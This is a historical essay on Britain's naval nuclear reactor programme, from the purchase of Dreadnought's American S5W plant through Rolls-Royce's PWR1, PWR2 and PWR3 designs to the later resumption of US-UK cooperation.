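Britain kept its own reactor project going because the purchase did not include a second plant. In August 1958 Admiral Sir Peter Reid, who was responsible for the navy's equipment, ordered work on the Dounreay prototype to continue, with a limit of £14.85 million over the next three years. Although Britain had not yet signed the contract for the American plant, he stopped further work on the prototype's core and control mechanisms, the most difficult part of the reactor, until the navy had some experience of the American design.

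### Building and starting Dreadnought

Standen returned to Barrow to lead the team that built and commissioned the submarine, with members from Vickers, Rolls-Royce and Associates and the Ministry of Defence. Roberts was his right-hand man and often ran the tests on the night shift, from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m. Westinghouse or Naval Reactors may well have had engineers on site to advise, but Hill and his colleagues describe the team in charge as British.

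Rickover came to Barrow for the launch on 21 October 1960. Roberts showed him round the works where Vickers had been testing the main machinery for HMS Valiant, the next British nuclear submarine. Rickover asked what a large hook was for, and Roberts explained that it held up part of the test rig for a raft carrying the turbines and gearbox. Rickover glared, grunted and walked on. According to Hill, he then went home and started the first major American programme to make nuclear submarines quieter. This is a fond recollection from some forty years later, and Rickover may have had other reasons. But it suggests that he could learn from the British, even though they were supposed to be the ones receiving help.

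NR-HA dates the first chain reaction in Dreadnought's reactor to 12 November 1962 and the start of sea trials to 12 December. Its chronology places the launch a year too late, so these dates may also be wrong, but they fit the submarine's commissioning in April 1963.

It is unclear who gave permission to install the plant and start the reactor. Rickover had strong control over this stage on American submarines. Duncan records that he held an examination before the reactor of USS Thresher first went critical and went on the boat's sea trial. The treaty gave him no right to do either with Dreadnought, but the terms of the sale may have, or the British may have invited his engineers to check the plant. The best documented American check on how the reactor would be run came earlier, when the British operators had to qualify aboard Skipjack.

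### Whether Britain could have done without the sale

Horlick recalls that some people in Britain deplored putting an American plant in a British warship and thought it wasted the work already done. The scientist Jack Edwards later claimed in a letter to Hill that Britain could have built its own submarine with a delay of about two years. He admitted that it would not have been as good as Skipjack, but thought it would have left the navy less dependent on "the whim of the U.S. Congress". Horlick had little doubt that the Admiralty could not have had a nuclear submarine at sea by 1963 without the S5W.

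The two men disagree less about dates than they seem to. Edwards's two extra years would have put a British boat at sea around the end of 1964, so he too thought it could not be ready in 1963. It is unclear whether two extra years would have been enough.

The history of the Dounreay prototype suggests that they would not. The prototype was supposed to start in January 1960, but its builders only began preliminary commissioning in early 1963, after Dreadnought's first trials. Horlick blames the engineering rather than the reactor theory. British firms had to learn to weld new materials, work to finer tolerances and keep everything far cleaner than they were used to. The designers had also paid too little attention to the steam machinery, which they thought they understood from surface ships. It was hard to fit, operate and maintain inside a narrow hull, and they had to redesign much of it.

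In September 1963 leaks appeared in the small nickel-alloy pipes of the primary circuit. Within weeks there were twelve, all near welds. The engineers suspected sulphur contamination, then a kind of corrosion that attacks metal under stress. They could not agree on a cause, and the plant had 1,658 such welds, so early in 1964 they decided to replace all the nickel-alloy piping. The first British core went critical on 7 January 1965, five years behind the original target. By Edwards's reckoning, an all-British submarine would already have been at sea.

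The purchase may account for some of this delay. It stopped work on the core, and Dreadnought must have occupied some of the best engineers. Without the purchase, the British team would have had the navy's full attention. Still, the bad welds and the cramped machinery had little to do with the purchase, and the core that started in 1965 was developed from the American one. A submarine built without American help might have had the same leaks at sea. Edwards's figure of two years looks optimistic, and Horlick's narrower claim about 1963 is almost certainly right.

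Nobody disputed Dreadnought's quality. British submariners later nicknamed HMS Swiftsure, the first of a class that Vickers was commissioning in 1970, "nearly as good as Dreadnought".

Horlick also argues that the British work had not been wasted, because without it the Americans might never have made such a generous offer. Rickover's own explanation, that he wanted to sell a plant because British engineers were asking so many questions, supports this argument. The engineers could ask those questions only because they were designing their own reactor. If they had still been working on gas cooling, Rickover would have had much less reason to offer anything.

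Edwards's complaint about Congress is harder to dismiss, because Britain could not have bought Dreadnought's plant if Congress had rejected the 1958 amendment. Britain also needed American permission for the replacement cores. Yet he conceded in the same letter that buying the S5W had probably later helped Britain build its Polaris submarines.

The purchase also made it harder to argue for a British reactor. Once the navy had a complete American plant, it had to persuade the Treasury that it still needed an expensive prototype in Scotland. In Horlick's account, the government then freely chose to "stand on our own feet" when it could have kept relying on American machinery. But Jones points out that the Americans had offered only one plant. For a second submarine, the navy would have had to ask Washington for new permission or finish its own reactor.

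## Rolls-Royce as the British reactor contractor

The Admiralty gave most of the responsibility for its submarine reactors to Rolls-Royce and Associates, the company formed in January 1959 to deal with Westinghouse. The company designed the next reactor, bought its parts, and ran the prototype at Dounreay for decades. In the United States, companies also designed the reactors, but Rickover's office kept final authority.

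### Delegated authority

From 1959 the company was the Royal Navy's "delegated design and procurement authority" for reactor plant, in Horlick's words. As design authority it was responsible for the reactor's design and any later changes, and as procurement authority it dealt with the other manufacturers. In May 1964 a minister told the Commons that several specialist firms were making the reactor parts and that Rolls-Royce and Associates co-ordinated them (Hansard 1964). Since the authority was only delegated, the Admiralty could in principle take it back.

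Babcock and Wilcox later joined Rolls-Royce, Vickers-Armstrongs and Foster Wheeler as an owner, and the company became fully part of Rolls-Royce in 1994.

Bussell, the naval captain in charge of the Dounreay site in the early 1980s, writes in *Dounreay Nuclear Submarine Prototype* that the navy used a contractor because the ministry wanted to build up lasting knowledge of a new technology. The ministry could not keep enough experts on its own staff. It also wanted the people who designed the reactor to run a working one, so that they would learn from its faults.

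The arrangement probably suited the Americans too. The 1958 agreement let them restrict who in Britain saw their information, and those restrictions were easier to apply when one company held most of it. But Rolls-Royce was also learning to work without American help.

The Admiralty formed the Dreadnought project team at Bath in 1957, when it ordered the submarine. Sir Rowland Baker led it, and its senior member was Louis Rydill, the naval architect who designed Dreadnought, according to The Naval Review's *Professor Louis Joseph Rydill OBE RCNC*. The scientists at Harwell answered to the team leader for their experiments until the Admiralty closed their section in 1959. A Director of Nuclear Propulsion later headed the navy's side of the work, and Jones treats his department as the British counterpart of Naval Reactors.

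At Dounreay this supervision was thin. The navy put a Captain Superintendent in charge of the site in 1961, and the company won the contract to operate it in 1965. In July 1983 the ministry had 11 people there and the company had 330. The ministry provided all the facilities, and the captain was responsible for nuclear safety and for checking the quality of the company's work. But he had immediate control over the workforce only in an emergency, and Bussell writes that he had to rely on a "harmonious relationship" with the company's manager. By 1992 the navy had six people there and the company about 400.

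With so few people, the captain had to judge technical advice that could be badly wrong. Some of the earliest advice was that if he dosed the water with sulphite to remove the oxygen, he could tolerate almost unlimited chloride, up to 1,000 parts per million. Chlorides in hot water can crack stainless steel, so operators now keep them very low.

The ministry also appointed the safety directorate of the UK Atomic Energy Authority as independent assessors for the whole naval programme, so it did not rely on the captain alone. Before a reactor could run, it needed a "justification", a detailed written case that its design, construction, modifications and operation were safe. Rolls-Royce and Associates repeatedly renewed the case for each core as trials produced new data. Both the ministry and the independent assessors examined it.

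### What Valiant took from the American plant

In 1960 the British compared the S5W with the plant they were building at Dounreay. HMS Valiant, which the Admiralty ordered that August, was the first submarine to benefit from the comparison. Vickers-Armstrongs was to build the boat, and Rolls-Royce and Associates was to supply the reactor plant.

The biggest change was the switch from Dounreay's low-alloy steel to stainless steel for Valiant's primary circuit. The designers also used American design codes for the pressure piping and components. The reactor vessel was still low-alloy steel, but with a stainless lining built up by welding. Horlick gives two reasons for the switch. Nobody had yet proved a low-alloy circuit in service, at sea or in a prototype, and low-alloy steel was no easier to fabricate, although the designers had expected it to be.

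The original choice of low-alloy steel turned out to be reasonable. A layer of magnetic oxide formed on the steel at Dounreay and protected it from corrosion, and the circuit was still working well some seventeen years later. The British could not have known this in 1960, so they chose the material with which there was more experience.

The other changes mostly made the plant simpler. The designers used fewer valves and fittings in the steam machinery and fewer remotely operated valves in the reactor compartment. They also improved access for maintenance and connected the cooling water of the main engines to that of the turbo-generators.

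Many of the study's recommendations were left out of Valiant because they cost too much or would have delayed the boat, and appeared about ten years later in the Swiftsure class. Valiant's steam machinery therefore remained very complicated. For example, its turbo-generators had their own condensers so that the submarine could run on electric drive with the main turbines stopped, which required extra pumps, pipes and controls. Horlick describes the complexity as a heavy burden on everyone who had to install, run or repair the machinery.

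Britain soon depended heavily on this plant. In December 1962 the United States agreed to supply Polaris missiles, and in February 1963 the British government ordered four missile submarines with propulsion plants based on Valiant's. It placed the order before any reactor of this design had run, either at Dounreay or at sea.

### Cores A, B and Z

Rolls-Royce and Associates developed three cores for this family of plants, which the British call PWR1. It tested each core at Dounreay, usually before the first submarine to use it entered service.

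| Core | First chain reaction at Dounreay | End of operation there | First used at sea in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 January 1965 | October 1967 | Valiant, then the Polaris submarines |
| B | 14 August 1968 | July 1972 | Swiftsure class |
| Z | December 1974 | 1984 | Trafalgar class |

(Bussell dates Core Z's first chain reaction to 14 December and Jones to 16 December.)

In 1961, as soon as the basic design of Valiant's plant was complete, the Admiralty approved the programme that led to Core B. According to Horlick, it did so to preserve the company's expertise in core design. Without a new core to work on, the designers would have moved to other work, and the navy had no other source of core designers. Core B had more power and a longer life.

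Work began in 1968 on Core Z, which was intended to have a still longer life and quieter coolant pumps. It was a variant of Core B and was originally called BZ. Hurford, who was in charge of the Dounreay site in 1992, writes in *Vulcan Naval Reactor Test Establishment* that the letters C to F belonged to designs that nobody built. The navy also fitted the newer cores to older submarines during refuelling.

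The prototype gave the company its own evidence on how the cores behaved, so Britain did not have to ask the Americans for it. Operators started Core A about 800 times and ran it for some 10,000 hours. Most measurements agreed closely with the designers' predictions, but near the end of the core's life the control rods absorbed fewer neutrons than expected. The prototype also revealed a serious problem with vortices in the cooling water inside the core, and the company developed a remedy that the navy fitted to its submarines.

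### How British PWR1 was

Sources disagree on how far PWR1 was a British design. Palmer, a senior engineer at Rolls-Royce, states in *Management of Key Technologies in the UK Naval Nuclear Propulsion Programme* that Valiant had the "first all-UK plant & core design". Hurford also lists Core A as the first British design. But Jones calls Core A a British development of the S5W core, and his thesis, *The Development of Nuclear Propulsion in the Royal Navy, 1946-1975* (2019), attributes the later core improvements to the purchase of the S5W. Horlick puts all the plants up to the Trafalgar class in one "S5W/Dreadnought family". Rolls-Royce's brochure *Our Submarines Business* labels the American plant in Dreadnought as PWR1.

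Palmer and Jones could both be right, since Palmer describes who designed the plant and Jones describes where the design came from. British engineers designed PWR1 and British firms built it, but its core was almost certainly developed from the American one. The Admiralty had stopped work on its own core in 1958 to wait for experience with the S5W. By the time Core A followed, the company had the S5W's drawings and, by its own account, the reasoning behind them. Hurford also lists Core A under Dreadnought, which went to sea with an American core. If the navy later replaced that core with a British one, the two must have been similar enough to fit the same reactor.

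Before the purchase, the Harwell team had already chosen the type of reactor and fuel and built its own test reactor. The raft that quietened Valiant's machinery was also British. In July 1959 a minister told the Commons that Britain could have solved the early problems at Dounreay by itself, but that this would have taken time (Hansard, 1959). His claim is reasonable, even though he was defending the programme. The S5W probably saved Britain years of work on the core and the primary circuit without supplying the whole later design.

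The American starting point also limited what the company could do. Horlick wrote in 1982 that the Trafalgar class had about as much power, core life and quietness as the S5W family could physically provide. The company had already tried a quite different reactor that let some of the water boil and had its steam generator inside the pressure vessel. After three years of intensive work, the reactor's power still fluctuated and the steam generator had serious faults. In 1976 the navy abandoned it for a new pressurised water design, PWR2.

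Jones is therefore right that Britain improved its cores independently of the United States, but the original design was American. Naval Reactors had no power to approve Core B or Core Z, and influenced them mainly through the design it had let Westinghouse sell.

### The pipe cracks at Dounreay

The leaks of September 1963 tested the British arrangement before the reactor had started. The nickel-alloy pipes had cracked along the boundaries between the metal's grains, in the heated zone beside each weld. The engineers examined the welding procedures, the alloy's composition, the flame used to preheat it, the cleaning agents, the cutting oils, the tube-drawing lubricants, and the dyes used to look for cracks. They also reconsidered the X-ray standards for accepting welds. Intensive laboratory tests confirmed none of the rival theories about the cause.

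The engineers did not know why the welds were cracking, so they could not tell which of the 1,658 would crack next. Repairing only the defective welds would not prevent further cracks, so all the nickel-alloy piping and fittings had to be removed.

Horlick does not say who made this decision. The company was responsible for the design, but the Admiralty was paying for the plant and its ministers had to answer to Parliament for the failures. Most likely the company recommended the replacement and the Admiralty approved it. The Americans seem to have had no part in it. In March 1964 a minister told the Commons that the Admiralty needed no specific American data to overcome the failures (Hansard (1964)). Britain could thus change a reactor plant without American approval, at least when the plant was its own.

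That month a member also asked whether anyone had consulted the British Welding Research Association or the Inter-Services Research Council about the design of the welded joints, and the minister replied "No" (Hansard (1964)). The company may well have had good welding engineers of its own, and the later investigation shows how hard the problem was. But outside specialists might have asked for more tests before the builders had made more than a thousand welds.

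The new pipes at Dounreay were made of low-alloy steel, partly because Valiant needed all the available stainless steel for its own replacement pipes. The valves took longest to make, so the engineers saved time by using some designs intended for other purposes. These were more complicated than necessary and needed extra maintenance for years. Valiant was so short of valves that it was given spares meant for Dreadnought.

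The cracks delayed the prototype by at most sixteen months, the time from the first leaks to the first chain reaction in January 1965, and ordinary commissioning would have taken some of that time anyway. Most of the delay came earlier. The first building programme, which put Dreadnought ahead of the prototype, had set the start for February 1962, according to Hansard (1963), so the plant was already nineteen months late when the leaks appeared. By November 1963 the government had spent about £27.5 million on it. During the delay, the engineers fitted a boiler from a destroyer, which let them test the steam machinery and begin training crews without the reactor.

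The time Valiant lost is harder to estimate. It entered service in 1966, about three years after Dreadnought, but the Polaris programme had taken priority over it, and the instruments that measure neutrons in the reactor also gave trouble. Horlick thinks the Polaris submarines benefited from the delay because they received a plant whose faults engineers had already found.

The repair also made the prototype a poorer guide to defects in the fleet, though this took decades to become clear. The navy wanted the prototype to run ahead of the submarines and develop common defects first, but after 1964 its circuit was low-alloy steel and theirs was stainless. The navy replaced much of the prototype's steel in 1973, but Hurford judges that the remaining ten years of operation were too short to reveal defects that come with age, since the early submarines had by then been in service for more than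 25 years.

### Design authority in a company or in government

Naval Reactors and the British ministry both hired firms to design reactors, but in the United States Rickover's headquarters could settle technical arguments itself. In Britain the company was responsible for the design, while the ministry set the requirements, paid, and decided with its outside assessors whether the reactor was safe to run.

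Horlick defends the British arrangement by comparing systems aboard one submarine, Valiant. Its reactor plant had an excellent record, but its steam machinery and hull systems caused constant trouble. He attributes the difference largely to the organisation that controlled the reactor plant's design and procurement, and he praises combining design, procurement and support in a single body. The comparison is good evidence for careful quality control but weaker evidence for giving the authority to a company, because the reactor also had a proven American model to follow and everyone involved knew that a failure could be dangerous. Horlick was also responsible for the programme he praised, and the company helped him with the paper.

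Bussell makes the more practical argument that a country with one small submarine programme may not be able to support a complete set of reactor experts in both industry and government. If it has to choose, it should put them where they will design and run reactors, because they will learn more there than by reviewing other people's drawings.

The argument for the American arrangement is that a customer without its own experts has to trust the supplier. Six naval staff at Dounreay could watch 400 company employees but could not redo their calculations. Government engineers can also overrule a firm that prefers a cheaper or more familiar solution. The drawbacks are that the government needs a large permanent staff, and that it can be unclear who is to blame when a design the government insisted on goes wrong.

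Britain reduced the risk by using outside assessors, who could question both the company and the ministry. Their reviews seem to have been serious. After a cover on one of the prototype's steam generators failed during a test in August 1971 and killed two men, the plant stayed shut for eight months, mainly because the company and the navy had to redo the safety case for running it.

Later work exposed weaknesses in the original safety cases. Horlick admits that the design and safety criteria of the 1950s had come to look "shallow", though they were the best available at the time, and that the S5W-based plants were hard to inspect. According to Hurford, by the late 1970s many assumptions about how the plant would behave in an accident rested on too little experimental evidence. The designers had compensated with very cautious assumptions. In the 1980s the navy spent about £5 million turning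 the old prototype into a test rig with eleven artificial leak paths. It expected to have simulated more than 400 serious accidents by August 1992. The results helped show how the existing submarines would cope with a leak.

In 2000 HMS Tireless, a Trafalgar-class submarine, developed a leak in its reactor cooling pipework. The way the weld failed suggested that other boats might have the same flaw, so the navy withdrew its attack submarines from service for inspection, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The rig could not find a bad weld in a submarine at sea, but a prototype that matched the fleet and was still running might have given some warning.

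These findings show that neither the company nor its official supervisors noticed every problem in time, and that some answers came only from expensive tests. They do not show that Britain was wrong to leave design authority with the company. Inspection may have been difficult because of the American layout, which Rickover's engineers had approved.

### The Unity contract and dependence on one supplier

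In January 2025 the Ministry of Defence and Rolls-Royce signed Unity, an eight-year contract worth £9 billion. It combines research, design, manufacture and support for submarines in service, and is probably the largest contract in the company's history, according to the Royal Navy's *Helping to power future defence* (2025). It averages about £1.1 billion a year, whereas the company's naval reactor work was worth £30 million in 1978 (Hansard, 1979). Inflation explains only part of the increase.

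The business has grown quickly. Palmer's presentation, which predates Unity, gives a workforce of about 2,000, while Rolls-Royce (2025) gives more than 5,000. The company plans to double the size of its Derby site to meet demand from the ministry and AUKUS (Rolls-Royce, 2025). Part of the new work is on reactors for Australian submarines.

Rolls-Royce is now Britain's only supplier of submarine reactors. In *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Plant*, it calls itself the country's "sole authority on naval nuclear propulsion" and the only organisation trusted to make the fuel. It has a commercial interest in presenting itself this way, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the civil safety regulator, also lists it as the design authority. Rolls-Royce operates the two nuclear sites that the regulator licenses at Derby, one for making fuel and one for the Neptune test reactor.

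Rolls-Royce has a strong position in any negotiation because the ministry cannot buy a reactor core from another British firm. If the ministry thinks a core is too expensive, it can delay the order or press for savings. The company also has few alternatives, because effectively only the British government can order its submarine reactors or approve their sale to an ally. Before Unity, the ministry had tried to reduce costs through a joint programme with Rolls-Royce, the shipbuilder BAE Systems and the maintenance firm Babcock. By 2019 they had committed to saving £900 million over ten years.

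A long contract helps the company hire and train people but gives the ministry fewer chances to renegotiate. The ministry also has to keep ordering new designs if it wants the company to remain able to produce them. Palmer lists exercising British design skills among the benefits of choosing a new reactor, PWR3, for the next missile submarines. The Admiralty had much the same reason for paying for core development in 1961. A second supplier would give the ministry a choice, but that supplier would have to recruit from the same small group of nuclear engineers. Palmer was already worried that a rapid expansion of civil nuclear power would compete for them.

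## What the United States withheld from Britain after Dreadnought, and what it later shared

The United States sold Britain the S5W reactor plant, showed British engineers how to build and run it, and trained its first operators. For some thirty years afterwards, Naval Reactors shared almost nothing about its newer submarine reactors, although the 1958 agreement allowed it to. This was partly why Rolls-Royce and Associates developed its later reactor cores alone. Over the same period, the United States supplied Britain with enriched uranium and with missiles for submarines that had British reactors.

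### When the exchange stopped

The contract between Westinghouse and Rolls-Royce expired in November 1963, seven months after Dreadnought entered service, according to the chronology in the book version of Jones's *The Development of Nuclear Propulsion in the Royal Navy, 1946-1975*. This is probably the best date for the end of the exchange, because Westinghouse, which made the plant, no longer had to answer British engineers' questions once the contract expired.

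A senior British submarine official gave an earlier date for the end of US sharing in the Naval Submarine League's *Submarine Technology Symposium Banquet Speech*, given to an American audience in about May 2009. He said Britain received the design and the operator training in 1958, "and that was essentially the end". He was compressing events, because the British operators trained on Skipjack, which was still on trials in 1959. But he and Jones agree that little or nothing followed Dreadnought.

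Neither man describes a formal decision to cut Britain off. None was necessary, because Article II of the 1958 agreement provided for exchanging information on military reactors only as far as both governments agreed. The article stayed in force throughout, but American officials could stop sharing information by agreeing to nothing more. Rickover was almost certainly the official whose agreement mattered, since he ran Naval Reactors until 1982.

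Neither man names a British request for reactor information that Rickover turned down, and there may have been few. The speaker recalled that the British knew they could not "be like Oliver and ask for more". The pipes at Dounreay began to leak in September 1963, with two months left on the Westinghouse contract, but a minister later told the Commons that the Admiralty needed no specific American data. This may have been true, or the Admiralty may have preferred not to ask because it expected Rickover to refuse.

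According to the speaker, the 1958 agreement barred foreign nationals from the reactor and propulsion compartments, including US Navy personnel on British submarines. The treaty contains no such ban, so the governments presumably imposed it under their powers to limit access. As a result, American officers could not see how Britain was running a plant derived from an American design.

Rickover did give way once, over the selection of British officers to train in the United States. He personally interviewed every American officer considered for nuclear training, according to the foreword to Duncan's book, and he tried to insist on interviewing the British officers too. Mountbatten replied that the Royal Navy would decide who was suitable.

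Cooperation on nuclear weapons went much further. British and American weapon designers exchanged design principles through joint working groups, many of which still existed in 2009. The United States sold Britain Polaris missiles under a 1963 agreement and later sold it the design of a missile compartment for Trident. The British compartment had 16 tubes but was otherwise the same as the American one in all significant respects. The Vanguard-class submarines therefore combined an American missile compartment with a reactor that Britain had designed without American help.

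### Why it stopped

The speaker attributed the policy to Rickover's belief that Britain had to own its design, understand it and "stand on their own two feet", and called this hard-nosed but "absolutely right". He was speaking some fifty years after the sale as a guest of the American submarine community, so he had reason to be generous. There is some documentary support for this account. Jones cites a minute of 24 January 1958 from Lord Selkirk to the defence minister for Rickover's view that Britain could in time produce and improve its own plants if it had an American one to start from. Jones also writes that the purchase was meant to let Britain build later plants without further demands on the United States. The policy resembles Rickover's rule of leaving American contractors responsible for their own designs.

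A second explanation is that Rickover wanted to protect his staff's time. Mountbatten recorded this motive in a memorandum of 29 January 1958, almost six years before the contract expired, but as Rickover's reason for offering to sell a plant. Rickover probably still had this concern in 1963. The submarine USS Thresher sank that April with everyone aboard, and his office had to deal with the inquiries while building reactors for a rapidly growing fleet.

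Rickover also feared leaks to Moscow. His secret testimony to Congress in February 1958 is good evidence of this, and his trip to the Soviet Union with Vice President Nixon in July 1959 is stronger evidence. On that trip he offered to exchange information with Soviet officials, and was willing to discuss American power reactors, the reactors that made plutonium for weapons, and the attempt to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. Neither the State Department nor the Atomic Energy Commission knew about the offer. According to Duncan, the naval programme was about all that Rickover held back.

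At Leningrad, Rickover refused to leave the icebreaker Lenin until his hosts let him into its reactor compartment, where he spent two or three hours. He thought the plant was rugged but poorly laid out. He came home convinced that the Soviet Union was far behind but able and determined. Duncan writes that Rickover saw more reason than ever to protect US naval reactor technology.

These restrictions were not aimed at Britain in particular. British security gave some cause for concern, as in January 1961 police arrested a spy ring that had been passing secrets from the navy's research establishment at Portland to Moscow. It is unclear whether the case influenced Rickover. Fear of leaks would explain why he withheld newer designs, but not why the United States kept sharing weapon secrets with Britain.

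The idea that Rickover feared blame for a British accident has the least evidence. The 1958 agreement already protected the American government against claims. He could still have worried about his reputation. The foreword to Duncan's book, by a submarine officer who had worked with him, says that even a small accident would have ended Rickover's career and set back the whole programme, but it is discussing American reactors. Refusing to help would also have been an odd precaution, because an accident in a reactor derived from the S5W would have embarrassed Naval Reactors whether or not it had given advice.

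The British may also have had too little to trade. Macmillan wrote that the Americans had expected to do all the giving under the 1958 agreement, though Britain was ahead of them in some respects on nuclear weapons. Jones adds that this lead did not extend to propulsion. American reactor engineers therefore had much less reason than weapon designers to keep meeting their British colleagues. However, British work on quiet machinery had apparently impressed Rickover at Barrow.

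The documents on staff time and secrecy all date from before the break, and Duncan admits that much of the diplomatic story was still too sensitive to publish in 1990. The speaker's explanation best fits the timing, because American help lasted until Britain had one working submarine and then stopped. The other motives would have made Rickover more comfortable with the decision, and he did not have to choose between them because they all led to the same policy.

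### The supply of American uranium

The 1958 agreement promised uranium only for Dreadnought's plant. On 7 May 1959, the two governments signed an amendment adding Article III bis, which let the United States supply material for British military reactors in general and let Britain send material for American military use in return.

Britain traded plutonium from its gas-cooled reactors for enriched uranium from the United States, which had far more capacity to produce it. According to figures the governments later published, between 1960 and 1979 Britain sent about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium and received about 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) and 6.7 kilograms of tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons.

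Britain stopped making HEU at its own plant at Capenhurst, in north-west England, in the early 1960s, at about the time it was learning to design its own submarine reactor cores. Since then it has relied mainly on uranium that the United States supplied or enriched. The exchange figures do not separate uranium for submarines from uranium for weapons, so nobody outside the two governments can say exactly how many British cores contained American material, but the dependence was certainly substantial.

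Supplying uranium gave the United States a hold over British submarines that sharing the S5W design did not, because it could in principle refuse to send more uranium but could not take back the drawings. There is no sign that it ever threatened to do so over a reactor design. Such a threat would also have been slow to work, since a reactor core lasts for years and Britain had its own stock of HEU. The Ministry of Defence declared nearly 22 tonnes in 2002, although some of that was in weapons or otherwise unavailable for new cores. Britain could also have started enriching uranium again, at considerable expense.

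Britain depended very little on Congress for later reactor designs, but it got uranium under an agreement that Congress could have blocked each time the governments renewed it. Edwards, the scientist who complained that buying the S5W had made Britain dependent on the whim of Congress, was therefore right about uranium but not about designs. The purchase did not cause the dependence on uranium, because a reactor designed by his own team would also have needed highly enriched uranium (HEU).

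### What Britain had to work out for itself

Britain's isolation from the American program was expensive. Around 1970 both countries wanted submarine reactors that could run with little or no pumping, because the pumps that push water through the core are noisy. In a natural-circulation reactor, hot water rises from the core and cooler water sinks to replace it, so operators can leave the pumps off at lower power. According to Duncan's history, Naval Reactors had developed such a plant, tested a prototype on land and installed one in USS Narwhal, which entered service in 1969.

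The British tried to get some natural circulation from the boiling reactor that they abandoned in 1976. One difficulty, according to Horlick, was that starting the pumps swept the steam bubbles out of the core. Water slows neutrons much better than steam does, so the chain reaction suddenly sped up. The American plant kept its water from boiling, so its design would not have shown the British how to solve this problem. But information about Narwhal might have persuaded them to try a less ambitious design first, and saved them some of the three years they spent on the boiling one.

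Metal fatigue caused trouble too. A submarine changes power often, which repeatedly heats and cools its pipes. As the British designed cores to last longer, the pipes had to survive more of these cycles. Horlick writes that a temperature change of as little as 10°C can start a crack under some loads. The British needed considerable research to learn how these cracks formed in stainless steel and how to shape pipes and place welds to avoid them. American engineers, who had been running pressurised water reactors at sea since 1955, must have faced similar problems.

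Naval Reactors could withhold its newest designs from Britain, but by the 1970s much of the general engineering was public. Many countries were building pressurised water reactors to generate electricity, and their operators had learned to inspect radioactive components by remote control. According to Horlick, this experience and refits of British submarines showed that the Royal Navy could inspect the parts of a reactor that mattered most for safety.

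The navy applied these lessons to PWR2, the pressurised water design it chose in 1976. The Admiralty Board wanted first to increase the safety margins, then to make the plant easier to inspect, and after that to gain more power, less noise, better resistance to shock and a longer core life. Nearly every major component changed, so the navy could not rely on its experience with PWR1 and had to pay for a second prototype at Dounreay. It saved some money by leaving the turbines and propeller shaft out of the prototype and testing them at Barrow.

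PWR2 went to sea in HMS Vanguard, which entered service in 1993, seventeen years after the navy chose the design. Its first core, Core G, powered the four Vanguard-class missile submarines. Rolls-Royce then developed Core H for the Astute class and designed it to last about thirty years without refuelling. As Jones argues, this was an achievement for a country working without American help, and it bore out Rickover's 1958 forecast.

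Core H also shows why Britain could not do without a prototype, which let the navy detect a problem before it appeared in a submarine. In January 2012 operators at Dounreay found low levels of radioactivity in the cooling water of the PWR2 prototype, which was running a Core H. In March 2014 the defence secretary, Philip Hammond, told the Commons that the cause was probably a tiny breach in the metal around the fuel. He announced that the navy would refuel Vanguard as a precaution, at a cost of about £120 million.

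### Officers and engineers cross the Atlantic again

Jones dates the return of cooperation to the mid-1990s in one part of his article and to the late 1990s in another. The British navy began sending a senior engineering officer to work at Naval Reactors, and the US Navy began sending one to work with the Director of Nuclear Propulsion in Britain. The 2009 speaker says cooperation fully resumed in 2000 and credits two directors of Naval Reactors, Admiral Bowman, who took over in 1996, and Admiral Donald. The accounts are compatible if the officers came first and the wider technical exchange followed a few years later.

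The speaker said the exchange took place under the 1958 agreement, supported by letters between Prime Minister Blair and President Bush. The governments did not need a new treaty. The clause that had let Rickover share nothing also let his successors share a great deal. Amendments in 2014 and 2024 later gave the cooperation a broader legal basis.

By 2009, 36 engineers from the American programme were in Britain, helping to design the country's next submarine reactor plant. Naval Reactors had once wanted fewer questions from the British, and it is not entirely clear why it changed its mind. The Soviet Union had gone, and the speaker cited common interests and shrinking resources as reasons for closer cooperation generally. He also called the exchange "two-way", which suggests that Naval Reactors now expected to learn from a partner with decades of separate experience.

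The Royal Navy made a concession in return, or at least dropped Mountbatten's old objection. The speaker announced that Admiral Donald had interviewed a British lieutenant and found him suitable for the American nuclear training programme, which the lieutenant had started the previous month. He was the first Royal Navy officer to pass such an interview.

### PWR3 and British independence

The visiting engineers were helping to design PWR3, the reactor plant for the new Dreadnought-class missile submarines. The Ministry of Defence had also considered keeping PWR2 or building an improved version of it. In May 2011 it told Parliament that it had chosen PWR3, which it described as based on an American design but using British reactor technology.

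Safety was the main reason. A 2009 assessment by the ministry's own nuclear safety regulator had found that British submarine reactors fell short of good practice in how well they could withstand a loss of cooling water after a pipe or vessel failed, and in how well the crew could control the submarine's depth if the reactor shut down suddenly. The ministry said a PWR3 plant would be simpler and safer, and would last longer with less maintenance. It estimated that each boat would cost about £50 million more to buy and run over 25 years than one with PWR2, but expected to recover the difference if the submarines served for longer.

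This finding was awkward because PWR2 had been designed above all to be safer than PWR1. The British had improved on the plant they bought in 1958, but standards had risen since the 1970s, and for most of that time they could not compare their reactors with the latest American ones. More contact with the Americans might have exposed the weaknesses earlier, but would not necessarily have fixed them, since the ministry would still have had to pay for a new design.

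It is hard to say how much of PWR3 is American. Jones writes that it contains elements of the S9G, the reactor in the US Navy's Virginia-class submarines, but he does not say which, and his source is a 2013 trade magazine article. The ministry's description suggests that the plant's layout came mainly from the Americans and the reactor itself mainly from the British, but the boundary between the two countries' contributions is secret.

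Britain gave up some independence. Its engineers no longer design the whole plant themselves, and the United States sets conditions on who may see any American information in it. If an American feature develops a fault, Rolls-Royce will want data from Naval Reactors. But Britain has kept its designers, its fuel factory and its experience with five generations of core. If the Americans ended the exchange now, Britain would be in a much stronger position than in 1963, when its only working submarine reactor was one it had bought from Westinghouse.

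The United States protected its secrets well by withholding information for so long. Britain could not leak a design it had never received, such as that of Narwhal's reactor. Withholding information also made Britain the self-reliant partner that Rickover said he wanted, and spared his staff decades of questions. As a result, Britain built two prototypes and a reactor that failed, and spent years on research that American engineers had probably already done.

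Withholding help gave the United States no influence over what Britain built. Once Rickover had stopped helping, he had nothing left to withhold, and his office had no say in Britain's later reactors. American engineers gained real influence over a British reactor only when they began working alongside its designers, because they could then point out weaknesses before the reactor was built.

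## American consent over sharing with other countries

By the 1980s the United States had almost no say over the reactors Britain designed for its own submarines, but Britain still needed American consent to sell them. This retransfer rule, part of the 1958 agreement, applied when Britain offered Canada a British-designed submarine in 1987. By then the United States had spent thirty years refusing most of the allies that asked it directly for the technology.

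### How the rule reaches a partner's own reactor

The consent rule covers any American information in a British reactor, though not the reactor itself. It is hard to sell such a reactor without sharing that information. For example, a supplier could reveal it by giving its partner drawings of the reactor core and explaining the reasons for the design.

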